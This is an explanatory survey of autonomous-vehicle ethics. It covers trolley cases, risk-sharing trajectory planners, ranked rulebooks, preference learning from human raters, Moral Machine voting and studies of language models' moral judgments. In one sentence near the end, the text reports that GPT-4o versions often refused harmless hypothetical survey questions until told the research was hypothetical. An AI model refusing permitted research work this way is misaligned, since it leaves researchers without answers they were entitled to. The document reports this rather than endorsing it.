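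The human driver in Waymo's model slowed only from 17 mph to 14 mph, a drop of 17² − 14² = 93 in squared speed, so that driver would have stopped in time from just under 10 mph. The true figure is probably a little higher, because a slower car also covers less ground before the driver reacts. A person driving past the school at 9 mph would therefore have avoided hitting the child, despite reacting more slowly than the software. Whether the Waymo should have gone that slowly depends on how much delay is acceptable to protect a child nobody can see yet.

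## From trolley cases to the risks of ordinary driving

Most decisions that matter for road safety affect who gets hurt without requiring anyone to choose a victim. Setting the speed at which a car passes a school is one example. Some philosophers and engineers therefore conclude that trolley cases, which have two options and certain deaths, are irrelevant to autonomous vehicles. Keeling answers four arguments for that conclusion, with mixed success.

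### Cases that may never happen

In 2018, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gave a reason to think that autonomous vehicles won't face trolley dilemmas. A car moving slowly enough to choose between victims is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while a car moving too fast to avoid one probably lacks the control to choose.

People in the industry make a more practical version of the argument. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, told *The Guardian* that the project's cars had never faced such a choice. He said that a car that did would usually have made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, and that the answer is almost always to brake hard.

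Keeling grants for the sake of argument that the dilemmas won't happen, but denies that they must occur on the road to be relevant. He compares trolley cases with the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts the behaviour of real gases well in many conditions. He argues that trolley cases can similarly show which features of an act make a moral difference.

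He uses them against Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that avoiding harm is the main safety goal for any driver. If harm were all that mattered, the surgeon in Transplant should kill his patient, which is a problem for the theory even if no car ever faces such a case. But the three called avoiding harm the main goal, not the only one, so the example refutes a stronger claim than theirs.

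Keeling's logical point is sound, but the comparison with gases makes trolley cases seem more useful than they are. Chemists can measure how far a real gas departs from the gas law at high pressure, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the gap between a verdict about a trolley case and the right verdict in traffic.

Chatham's point also still holds as advice about priorities. If a fleet drove four million miles a week and faced one crash dilemma every billion miles, it would face one about every five years. An engineer would probably save more lives by spending a month on improving pedestrian detection than on crash dilemmas.

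But "brake hard" is itself an answer to the moral design problem. A car that always brakes will never ram the skidding motorcyclist or swerve towards one person to save five. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that braking should be the default in a crash. He supports this by observing that philosophers have not agreed on why it is sometimes permissible to redirect a danger, and that current systems cannot always tell how many people are involved. He reaches the first point by working through Foot's and Thomson's cases, so his argument draws on trolley cases even though the car he defends would not weigh such choices.

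### Certain deaths and mere risks

Another objection is that real crashes have moral features that trolley cases leave out, such as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that these features don't cancel the ones the trolley cases isolate, since letting someone die is either morally relevant or not.

Designers who took a weight for killing from Transplant could easily apply it where it doesn't belong. The philosopher Shelly Kagan warned in 1988 against assuming that a feature which makes a difference in one pair of cases makes the same difference everywhere. For example, the distinction between killing and letting die seems to matter less when the person killed is himself the danger, as the motorcyclist is.

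In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made a deeper version of the objection, arguing that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about outcomes known for certain. Keeling answers with standard expected utility theory, which separates the probability of an outcome from its value. Trolley cases help only with the values. Real crashes also raise the problem of probabilities, but there is no point in calculating expected utility before deciding what counts as utility.

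His answer works if the only moral question about a risk is how bad the possible outcomes are. Suppose a fleet can use one of two routes past roadworks. The first gives one road worker a 1% chance of being killed, and the second gives each of 1,000 pedestrians a 1-in-100,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 either way. Many people would prefer to spread the risk, but a trolley case can't test that preference, because everyone in it is either certain to die or perfectly safe.

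Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include an unfair distribution of risk, but designers would still have to think about risky cases to work out the value of such a distribution. Nyholm and Smids are therefore right that trolley cases omit something important, though they have not shown that the cases are useless. Noah Goodall drew the constructive conclusion in a 2016 paper that proposed treating the ethics of AVs as risk management.

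### What a vehicle could use, and who should decide

Himmelreich also argues that answers based on trolley cases suit planning software built from written rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks. Keeling concedes that this point counts against crash algorithms, but replies that philosophers need only supply a criterion of rightness.

That reply succeeds, and later engineering suggests he conceded too much. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner whose cost function has separate terms for several moral principles, and they ran it in simulation. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, build a similar measure of risk into a learned planner. During training, the planner earns rewards for good driving, subject to a limit on the total risk it imposes. The penalty for risk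 rises when the planner exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. The trained network contains no readable rule about cyclists, but its designers chose the risk limit.

The last argument is political. People disagree about moral principles, and Himmelreich thinks trolley cases prompt individual choices, whereas society needs a compromise. Keeling agrees that a solution must be broadly acceptable but does not think that is enough. If the public agreed on an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. He adds that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, yet most people accept them.

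This shows that moral argument belongs in the debate, but murder is a poor comparison because nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong. Germany's Ethics Commission could not fully agree on whether a car may choose the course that kills the fewest people. When several answers are defensible, somebody needs the authority to choose one, and another trolley case won't give anyone that authority. Keeling accepts that the problem has this political element.

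### A few centimetres at a time

The same disagreements arise in ordinary traffic, even without an imminent fatal crash. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) points out that routine driving creates conflicts between legality, efficiency and comfort, and that planners with rigid rules handle them badly. A car might have to cross a solid line, for instance, to give a cyclist enough room. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a statement from the IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that ordinary decisions about braking and distance determine which road users bear more risk.

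Each of these decisions has a tiny effect, but a fleet repeats it many times. Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists 500 million times a year, and its designers can choose how far out the cars move. Moving out protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. The figures are invented:

| Position when overtaking | Cyclist's risk of death per pass | Risk of a death in a car per pass | Cyclists killed per year | Car occupants killed per year | Total |
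|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 30 cm further out | 3 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 60 cm further out | 2 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Moving out by 30 cm lowers a cyclist's risk by only 2 in 100 million per pass, but over a year it saves ten cyclists and kills five more car occupants. A fleet designed to minimise harm would use this position. If it were unavailable, the designers could not choose between the other two by counting deaths, because both lead to 30. They would have to decide whether it matters that most of the dead are cyclists in one case and people in cars in the other. Kauppinen holds that the users of driverless cars are responsible for the risk, which would make the wider of the two positions fairer.

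Nobody could identify the five occupants who died because of the change. The overall pattern would also be hard to see, because deaths vary by chance from year to year. A fall from 25 to 15 is only about 1.6 standard deviations, so a regulator with one year of data for each setting could not be confident that the setting had made a difference. The designers' risk estimates would be better evidence than the casualty figures.

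Total deaths also don't show who has gained. Hölzer warns that a system designed to reduce crashes may shift risk from people inside vehicles to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. If the fleet replaced the widest position with a new design that killed 22 cyclists and four occupants, total deaths would fall by four, but more than twice as many cyclists would die.

Braking before a crossing raises a similar question about time. If a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and might step out, a car could slow from 30 mph to 20 mph for the last 40 metres, delaying its passengers by about 1.5 seconds. If a fleet did this a billion times a year with one passenger in each car, the passengers would lose about 47 years in total. Norcross would compare that total with the deaths prevented. Scanlon would deny that so many trivial delays can add up to something as serious as one death.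 A designer has to take a side before choosing how hard the car should brake.

### How a planner can share out risk

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built makes such choices explicit. They had noted in an earlier paper, *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), that a planner has a continuous range of paths rather than a trolley's two tracks. Their planner samples many of these paths and calculates the risk to each road user on each one, where risk means the expected harm to that person alone.

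Severity ranges from 0, for no harm, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from American crash records, using the speeds and masses involved, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Mass matters because the lighter party in a collision undergoes the larger change in velocity. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg including the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 94% of the combined change in velocity.

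The model leaves out age and gender but includes the mass of each vehicle, so it estimates less harm to people in a heavy car than to those in a light one. Lin's complaint on behalf of the Volvo owner therefore applies to this model too, at least when the planner is designed to keep total risk low.

Before comparing paths, the planner rules out any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. In one example, overtaking some cyclists would exceed the maximum, so the car stays behind them. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner compares them by risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time. This avoids leaving the car with no permitted option, as an absolute limit can.

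The risk part of the cost function combines the average risk, the inequality between people's risks, the worst injury anyone could suffer, and each person's responsibility for the danger. An invented example with one passenger and one cyclist shows how these considerations can conflict. Its probabilities are far higher than in normal driving to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
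| Passenger's risk | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Average risk | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Difference between the two risks | 0.08 | 0 |
| Worst possible severity | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Path A has the lower average, while path B is more equal and has the milder worst case. If the designers use only the average and the difference, with weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>E</sub>, the costs are:

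cost of path A = 0.05*w*<sub>A</sub> + 0.08*w*<sub>E</sub>

cost of path B = 0.06*w*<sub>A</sub>

Path B has the lower weighted total when 0.08*w*<sub>E</sub> is greater than 0.01*w*<sub>A</sub>, that is, when the weight on equality is more than one eighth of the weight on the average. Path B makes the risks more equal but raises total risk by 20%, from 0.10 to 0.12.

Responsibility changes the threshold because the planner can discount the risk to someone who has broken a traffic rule when it calculates the average. If the cyclist has jumped a red light and the discount is 40%, her risk counts as 0.054 on path A and 0.036 on path B. The averages become 0.032 and 0.048, so the planner now chooses path B only if the weight on equality is more than one fifth of the weight on the average. Geisslinger and colleagues also assign a little responsibility to every motor vehicle, because its mass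 and speed create danger on the road. They never discount anybody's risk completely.

A drawback of the equality term is that it can favour a path that is worse for one person and better for no one. Suppose path B is blocked, and the only alternative to path A is path C, which leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.09 and raises the passenger's to the same level, with the same severity. If the average, the difference and the worst severity all have a weight of one, the total is 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.9 = 1.03 for path A and 0.09 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.99 for path C. The planner would choose path C for its lower total unless comfort or travel time favoured path A enough to outweigh the gap.

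Philosophers' levelling-down objection is that equality seems to give a reason for harming one person without helping another. Designers could answer it by first removing any path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, their objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. Paths A and B are a simple example. Moral principles conflict outside software too, so conflict alone is not a reason to reject the planner, but it means that much of the moral judgement lies in choosing the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend particular weights but say that road users should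 reach a social consensus on them, which brings back Himmelreich's political question.

For the experiment, they gave the principles equal weights and compared the ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The selfish planner minimised only the AV's own risk, and the standard planner ignored risk altogether. Among the 100 highest risks, vulnerable road users faced much lower risk under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the AV's own risk was similar.

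In the simulated crashes, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the AV. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the AV did, so the team could not test the responsibility principle. The experiment shows that a planner can redistribute the risk it calculates, but gives only weak evidence that doing so would mean fewer cyclists are hurt.

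### The worst-off person

The term for the worst possible injury is a form of maximin, a rule Geisslinger and colleagues take from Rawls, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible. Their version ignores probability, and this can lead to strange choices. Suppose the passenger is safe on either of two paths, but one gives a cyclist a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a severity of 0.9, and the other gives her a 5% chance of a collision with a severity of 0.8. The term favours the second path because the collision would be less severe, even though that path is more than 40,000 times as risky for the cyclist.

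With equal weights, the first path has a total of 0.90, almost all of it from the worst-case term. The second path's total is lower, at 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.8 = 0.86, so the car takes it. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise that the worst-case term neglects low probabilities, and they let designers shrink it by raising the severity to a power. In this example, the power would have to be about 27 before the car chose the first path. Setting a maximum acceptable risk below 0.04 would be a simpler remedy.

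Leben's Rawlsian algorithm avoids this mistake because it compares people's chances of survival. If severity stands for the chance of dying in a collision, the cyclist has a 99.9999% chance of surviving on the first path and 96% on the second, so the car takes the first. Between paths A and B, the algorithm chooses B, because the lowest chance of survival is 94% on B and 91% on A.

The weakness of Leben's algorithm is that it ignores how many people are nearly as badly off as the worst-off person. If one path gives a single cyclist a 10% chance of dying and another gives each of 20 people at a bus stop a 9% chance, the algorithm chooses the second. It does so because the highest risk anyone faces falls from 10% to 9%, even though the expected number of deaths rises from 0.1 to 1.8. Someone could accept Kamm and Scanlon's argument that every person's presence should make a difference and still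 reject this result.

As Keeling objects, a car lacks the exact information such algorithms need, and this causes more trouble for maximin than for a sum of expected deaths. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shape behind a parked van is a child, who would have a 20% chance of surviving if the car took a certain path. For that path, the possible child adds 0.008 to the sum.

Designers using Leben's algorithm must decide whether the car should count the child. If it counts her, the lowest chance of survival drops to 20%, and a child who probably isn't there determines the path. If it doesn't, she has no influence on the path. Designers could avoid this sudden jump by combining the chance that she is there with her chance of survival, which gives a 99.2% chance that no child dies. But they would then be comparing real people with possible ones, which Rawls's theory was not designed to do.

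### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues for a different reason. It estimates risk only from the AV's point of view, although other road users may have different information. When an AV in another driver's blind spot is about to cut in, its planner has that information but the driver doesn't. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt. This second criticism seems wrong, because the earlier planner's severity formula gives the lighter party a larger change in velocity.

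Their own planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the AV's next move and uses that estimate to calculate the person's risk. They tested three versions. The egoistic version counts only the risk to the AV, the altruistic version counts only the risk to others, and the collective version weights both equally.

They simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 involving merging traffic, and 65 taken from recordings of an American highway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version increased the AV's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version produced the most risk overall, because it put the AV in considerable danger without consistently reducing the risk to others much further.

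The collective version lost little travel time, covering only about 1% less distance than the egoistic version at the T-junctions. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to join behind them when they could not.

The collective score adds the risks on both sides of each possible collision, much as a harm-minimising car would. It has no term for equality or for the worst-off person. Designers may therefore be able to remove some of a selfish planner's unfairness by counting the risk to other people, before they need to choose between theories of fairness.

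These percentages are not a forecast of fewer injuries. The team made all but 65 of the scenarios by hand, and also set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the AV. Those road users did not react to the AV. A driver surprised by a car from her blind spot may feel in danger even if a collision is very unlikely. On a real road she might swerve, which would create a physical risk. In the simulation she kept to her path, so part of the improvement may come from the AV being easier to predict rather than less likely to hit her.

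### Ranked rules instead of weights

All these planners add their costs together, so a large enough gain in comfort or travel time can outweigh some risk, at least below the maximum acceptable level. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) develops an alternative called a rulebook, which scores how badly a path breaks each rule and ranks the rules by importance. A path that does worse on one rule can make up for it only by doing better on a higher-ranked rule. Designers may leave two rules unranked, for example if they can't decide whether protecting property matters more than protecting animals.

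In Wongpiromsarn's example, an AV is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them will step into the road whatever the car does, a further 0.9% chance that one will do so if the car slows at all, taking this as an invitation to cross, and a further 1% chance that one will do so only if it brakes sharply. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

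| Option | Chance of a collision | Expected collision score | Lower-ranked rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Move over by one metre | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently has an expected collision score almost eight times that of keeping speed, because more people step out and the car is still going fast enough to hit them.

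The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below both and are not ranked against each other. If the designers tolerate no violation of any rule, only stopping and moving over satisfy the top rule, and stopping is better for lane keeping. The car would therefore stop beside every group of people on a pavement. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the same difficulty, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

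Wongpiromsarn's solution is to give each rule a tolerance and ignore violations below it. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, keeping speed is best. If they don't accept that risk but allow the car to leave its line by a metre, moving over is best. If they judge collisions by the worst case and tolerate an impact at 13 metres per second but not at 15, slowing gently is best.

A weighted sum can produce some of the same choices. If every other rule has a weight of one, the car keeps its speed when the weight on the expected collision score is below about 4.4 and moves over when that weight is higher. This weight is based on comparing squared speeds with metres of sideways movement, so it would mean little to a regulator. A regulator could much more easily question a tolerance of one collision in 1,000, and probably would. A fleet that passed a million such groups a year would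 hit about 1,000 pedestrians at 34 mph, even though each decision to keep going was optimal under the rulebook.

Wongpiromsarn proves that rulebooks never produce preference cycles like that of the driver who ignored small differences in risk when passing a cyclist. A tolerance avoids such cycles because it ignores risks below a fixed level rather than small differences between options. But a rulebook may be incomplete. If one path is more comfortable and another is better for traffic flow, the rulebook may rank neither above the other, and the planner needs another way to choose.

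A rulebook also protects only the people its rules mention. Wongpiromsarn's example was inspired by a crash in Romania, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. The example has no oncoming traffic, so moving over seems to have almost no downside. The top rule in the example covers only collisions with pedestrians, and the designers would have to add another rule for the risk to people in the other lane to affect the choice.

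## Teaching a machine to judge as people do

Whether a planner uses weights, limits or ranked rules, somebody has to choose the numbers. Few people could say what weight a cyclist's risk should have, but most can say which of two outcomes they find worse. Preference learning trains a system on people's choices between pairs of options, so that the system scores new options as those people would. AI companies train chatbots in much the same way, by asking people to pick the better of two replies.

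### From choices to scores

The method has three steps:

1. People compare two options, such as two manoeuvres in the same crash, and pick the one they think is better.
2. A model gives every option a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's picks.
3. A policy, the part of the system that decides what to do, learns by trial and error to get the highest score.

Most systems link scores to choices with a logistic formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that also appeared in the "value of life" model of simulator drivers:

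probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

Suppose a car can swerve and break one person's leg (A) or stay in its lane and break two people's legs (B). The model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, it predicts a 69% chance that a person will prefer A. If a rater picks A, training with a step size of one raises A's score by 0.31, the probability the model had given to B, and lowers B's score by the same amount. The scores become 1.51 and 0.09, and the prediction rises to 81%. If the rater picks B instead, A's score falls by 0.69 and B's rises by 0.69, which lowers the prediction to 36%. Over many comparisons, the difference settles where the prediction matches the share of people who pick A. If 70% pick A,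 the difference settles at about 0.85.

The model scores features, such as the number of people in each path, so one rater's answer also changes the scores of many other options that share those features. The model can therefore score crashes that no rater has seen. But a feature's score can rise just because it happened to appear in the options people preferred.

The difference between two scores measures how far people agree, which can be unrelated to how much is at stake. If 90% of people would rather a car hit a bin than a lamp post, and 90% would rather it injured one person than two, the difference is 2.2 in both cases. A planner that multiplied these scores by probabilities, as expected utility requires, would treat the two choices as equally serious. Maximising the score also exaggerates majorities, because a policy that does so never chooses B, even though the model predicts that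 31% of people would.

### A policy trained by two raters

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied preference learning to crash dilemmas. When braking cannot prevent a collision, their system takes over and either keeps course, swerves left or swerves right. They wrote 200 scenarios using a codebook of written rules and turned each into 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction. A driving simulator can provide the same measurements, but they did not run the scenarios in one. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing.

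The codebook also supplied an answer key. The "utilitarian" answer was the manoeuvre with the fewest pedestrian casualties, which meant keeping course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. Separately, two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics, looked at pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A reward model learned from their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy then trained on a composite reward:

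total reward = 0.3 × (basic safety reward) + 0.7 × (score learned from the raters)

The researchers could add a third term with explicit penalties, for example for each casualty, but they left it off by default.

After two million training steps, the policy chose the casualty-minimising answer in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). When the researchers removed the raters' preferences and trained the policy on the basic reward alone, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters, who were ordinary people, favoured inaction (an omission bias) and self-sacrifice over redirecting harm, and that the policy faithfully learned these preferences.

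The paper's other results suggest a simpler explanation. The policy never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the full set of scenarios. If the test cases had the same mix, swerving left was correct in 20 of them, and the policy was right in 17 of the other 20. Its errors would then come almost entirely from never swerving left. An omission bias should make a policy less likely to swerve in either direction, but this one still swerved right. A preference for self-sacrifice would explain the pattern only if the left swerves differed morally from the right ones, and Mbrice and colleagues report no such difference.

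The reward model also overfitted, meaning it learned accidental features of the raters' comparisons. During training, the learned score levelled off while the policy's results, measured by casualties, kept getting worse. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to noise in the raters' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the policy learned those preferences faithfully. They do not report how often the raters chose inaction or self-sacrifice, so readers cannot compare the policy's choices with the raters'.

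The meaning of self-sacrifice is also unclear, because the paper sometimes defines the utilitarian answer by total casualties and sometimes by pedestrian casualties alone. Under the narrower definition, sacrificing the passengers to save pedestrians would be the utilitarian answer rather than a departure from it.

The 90.3% figure is the highest point on a training curve. It can't be a share of 40 cases, since 36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%. The two headline figures may therefore not come from the same test. The findings concern only these two raters, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, so each person's quirks affect half of the evidence.

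Three simple checks would help separate moral preferences from training failures. The researchers could mirror every scenario left to right and see whether the policy still avoids swerving left. They could hold back some of the raters' comparisons from training and test whether the reward model predicts them. They could also reverse which option counts as acting, as the OMIT benchmark does for language models, to find out whether the raters cared about the outcome or just preferred inaction.

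Mbrice and colleagues also ask whether human feedback is the right tool for teaching a machine a particular moral theory, a question that doesn't depend on their results. Designers who want a car to minimise casualties can write a formula for that directly. They have a reason to ask raters only if they think people's judgements contain something the formula leaves out. In that case, a low score against the formula doesn't show that the training failed.

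### Why "keep course" is not Kant's rule

Mbrice and colleagues also trained a "Kantian" version, for which the correct answer in all 200 scenarios was to keep course. The policy learned this reliably, but a program that ignored the road would also have answered correctly every time. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the result only as a check that their training process works.

Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, and should never treat others merely as a means. Neither idea implies that a car must keep its course. If five people are in its lane and the next lane is empty, the "Kantian" answer is still to hit the five, even though swerving would not treat anyone merely as a means and it is hard to see why anyone would want all cars to stay in their lane in that situation.

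One of the paper's optional penalties is a more plausible rule, which deducts 100 points for a swerve that hits someone and nothing for a swerve into empty space. This rule rests on the assumption that a car uses anyone it swerves into, but by Thomson's test it usually doesn't, because the swerve would work just as well if nobody were there. To test a Kantian constraint, researchers would need pairs of scenarios with equal casualties, where the car's plan depends on hitting someone in only one of them.

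### Letting learned preferences vote

An earlier project had far more raters. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 each. Their system learns a separate set of weights for each person, showing how much that person cares about features such as the number and ages of the victims. It then combines everyone's weights into one summary model. A car would consult this model only if it couldn't avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

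The car would then need a voting rule to turn the predicted preferences into a decision. Plurality voting counts only first choices, while the Borda count gives points for every place in a person's ranking, so the two can produce different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule makes no difference in their model, where an option's appeal varies from voter to voter around a central score, with the same spread for every option. A rule will always accept the option with the highest central score if it treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. The car can therefore pick the option with the highest score without running a vote.

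Noothigattu and colleagues model voters in a way that also prevents removing losing options from changing the winner of a Borda count. Their abstract example of this inconsistency can be applied to a car with five possible manoeuvres. Half the voters rank them A, B, C, D, E, and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. The Borda count gives four points for first place, three for second, and so on down to none for last. Counting one ballot from each half, A wins with six points to D's five. Now suppose a parked van makes B and C impossible. The rankings become A, D, E and D, E, A, and first place is worth two points, so D beats A by three points to two.

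Averaging voters' weights, as this system does, creates a different problem, because a minority can win less than its share of disputes. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines this effect. Suppose 70% of voters care only about how many people survive, and 30% care only about who was crossing legally. The average gives the number of survivors a weight of 0.7 and legality 0.3. If the options vary evenly in both respects, the two groups disagree in half of all cases, and the minority gets its way in about 26% of those. When the groups' priorities are more opposed, so that they disagree in five cases out of six, the minority wins only about one dispute in eight.

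The majority can do even better by lying. Here it could claim to prefer saving people who cross illegally, with a weight of about −0.43. That would cancel out the minority's influence and leave a car that decides only by the number of people saved. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever voting reaches a state in which neither group could gain by changing its answers. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no reason to lie, because no car was going to use their answers. They would have a reason if a regulator announced that every vehicle would use the results.

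One alternative is to pick a person at random and use only that person's weights. The minority then has a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody gains by lying. But a single draw could make the whole fleet follow one person's bizarre views. A new draw for every crash would limit that person's influence, though two identical crashes could then have different victims, as with the lotteries between motorcyclists. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better voting method alone can reconcile conflicting values, and suggest that people may also need to discuss those values.

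### How close language models come to people's answers

Language models learn from large amounts of text, so they may pick up moral preferences without anyone collecting comparisons for that purpose. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most answered 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, and the slower reasoning models answered 5,000.

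Takemoto calculated the same nine average effects for each model as the original researchers had calculated for people, then measured the distance between the two lists:

distance = √(sum, over the nine factors, of (model's effect − human effect)²)

For example, the human effect was 0.49 for sparing the young and 0.06 for staying on course. If a model had effects of 0.79 and 0.46 for these and matched people on the other seven factors, its distance from people would be √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.5.

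Larger models were closer to the human average. The distance was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to people than others of the same size, especially among the smaller models. Takemoto had to use estimated sizes for commercial models. Because 95% of the models dated from 2024 or 2025, the trend may not hold for newer ones.

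A shorter distance from the human average isn't always an improvement. That average includes a preference for executives over homeless people, so a model that ignored social status would score worse than one that copied this preference. Takemoto notes that the average mostly reflects Western participants and does not present it as a universal moral standard. The distance also weights all nine factors equally, although a difference of 0.3 may matter much more on social status than on staying in lane.

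In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained models on a theory of how to choose instead of on people's answers. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 artificial examples of a game in which players can cooperate or cheat. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it did, an idea the researchers take from Kant.

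The researchers then gave both versions, and the original GPT-4o, questions from two of the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues. The models often refused to answer until the researchers told them the research was hypothetical. Roughly a quarter of the people surveyed had thought it moral to stay on course and kill ten pedestrians rather than one passenger, but none of the models gave that answer in any of its 200 sessions.

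The scenario in the other survey had 20 pedestrians and two people in the car. The table gives average answers on a scale up to 100. Lu and colleagues used a published graph to estimate the human figures for buying a life-saving car.

| Question | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How appropriate is it to save the most lives, with a relative on board? | 60 | 96 | 100 | 94 |
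| Would you buy a car that saves the most lives, with a relative on board? | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Would you buy that car, with a coworker on board? | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Would you buy a car that protects its passengers, with a relative on board? | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

Lu and colleagues argue that the training gave each version stable preferences that carried over to a new subject. The moral version did treat relatives and coworkers alike. But the self-interested version gave a zero to the car that protects its passengers, which a self-interested buyer should want. It seems to have learned to play the game selfishly without becoming selfish about crashes, perhaps because 400 examples were too few to override GPT-4o's earlier safety training.

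### What agreement with an average shows

An average can hide how divided people are. Suppose 60% of people would swerve in a dilemma and 40% would stay. A model that always swerves matches 60% of their answers, which is the best any model can do. A model that reflects the split by swerving 60% of the time matches only 52% on average. Developers who judge models by how often they match individual answers will therefore prefer one that never gives the minority's answer.

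In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict what share of people choose each answer to a question. They used 20 sets of human answers, including some from the Moral Machine. They measured error by adding up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares and halving the total. If 60% of people would swerve, predicting that everyone will is wrong by 40 percentage points, while guessing an even split is wrong by 10. The best of the 45 models scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is as good as guessing an even split and 100 is perfect. The leading models were worse at predicting choices in moral dilemmas than answers to opinion surveys.

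Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided. On questions with two possible answers, the benefit disappeared when people split about 76% to 24%. Hu and colleagues explain that this training rewards a single best response, so the model's output poorly reflects the alternatives. The usual training is therefore most likely to hide disagreement on crash dilemmas that divide the public.

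Models can also fail to reflect a single person's uncertainty. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models with people on choices between patients. The original models never expressed indecision, but after training on a small set of human decisions, they did so in a substantial share of their responses. They also predicted people's choices better, though they still missed many. A car can't refuse to choose, but its designers could treat indecision as a sign that they need a legal rule or a lottery.

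Averaging people's judgements may also produce a rule that nobody holds. If half the public counts a death caused by leaving the lane as one death and the other half counts it as nine, the average is five. A car following the average would leave its lane and kill one person to save six, but not to save four. The first half of the public would swerve in both cases, and the other half in neither. The rule can still be defended politically, since laws are often compromises that no legislator would have chosen alone, but its agreement with the average adds no evidence that it is morally correct.

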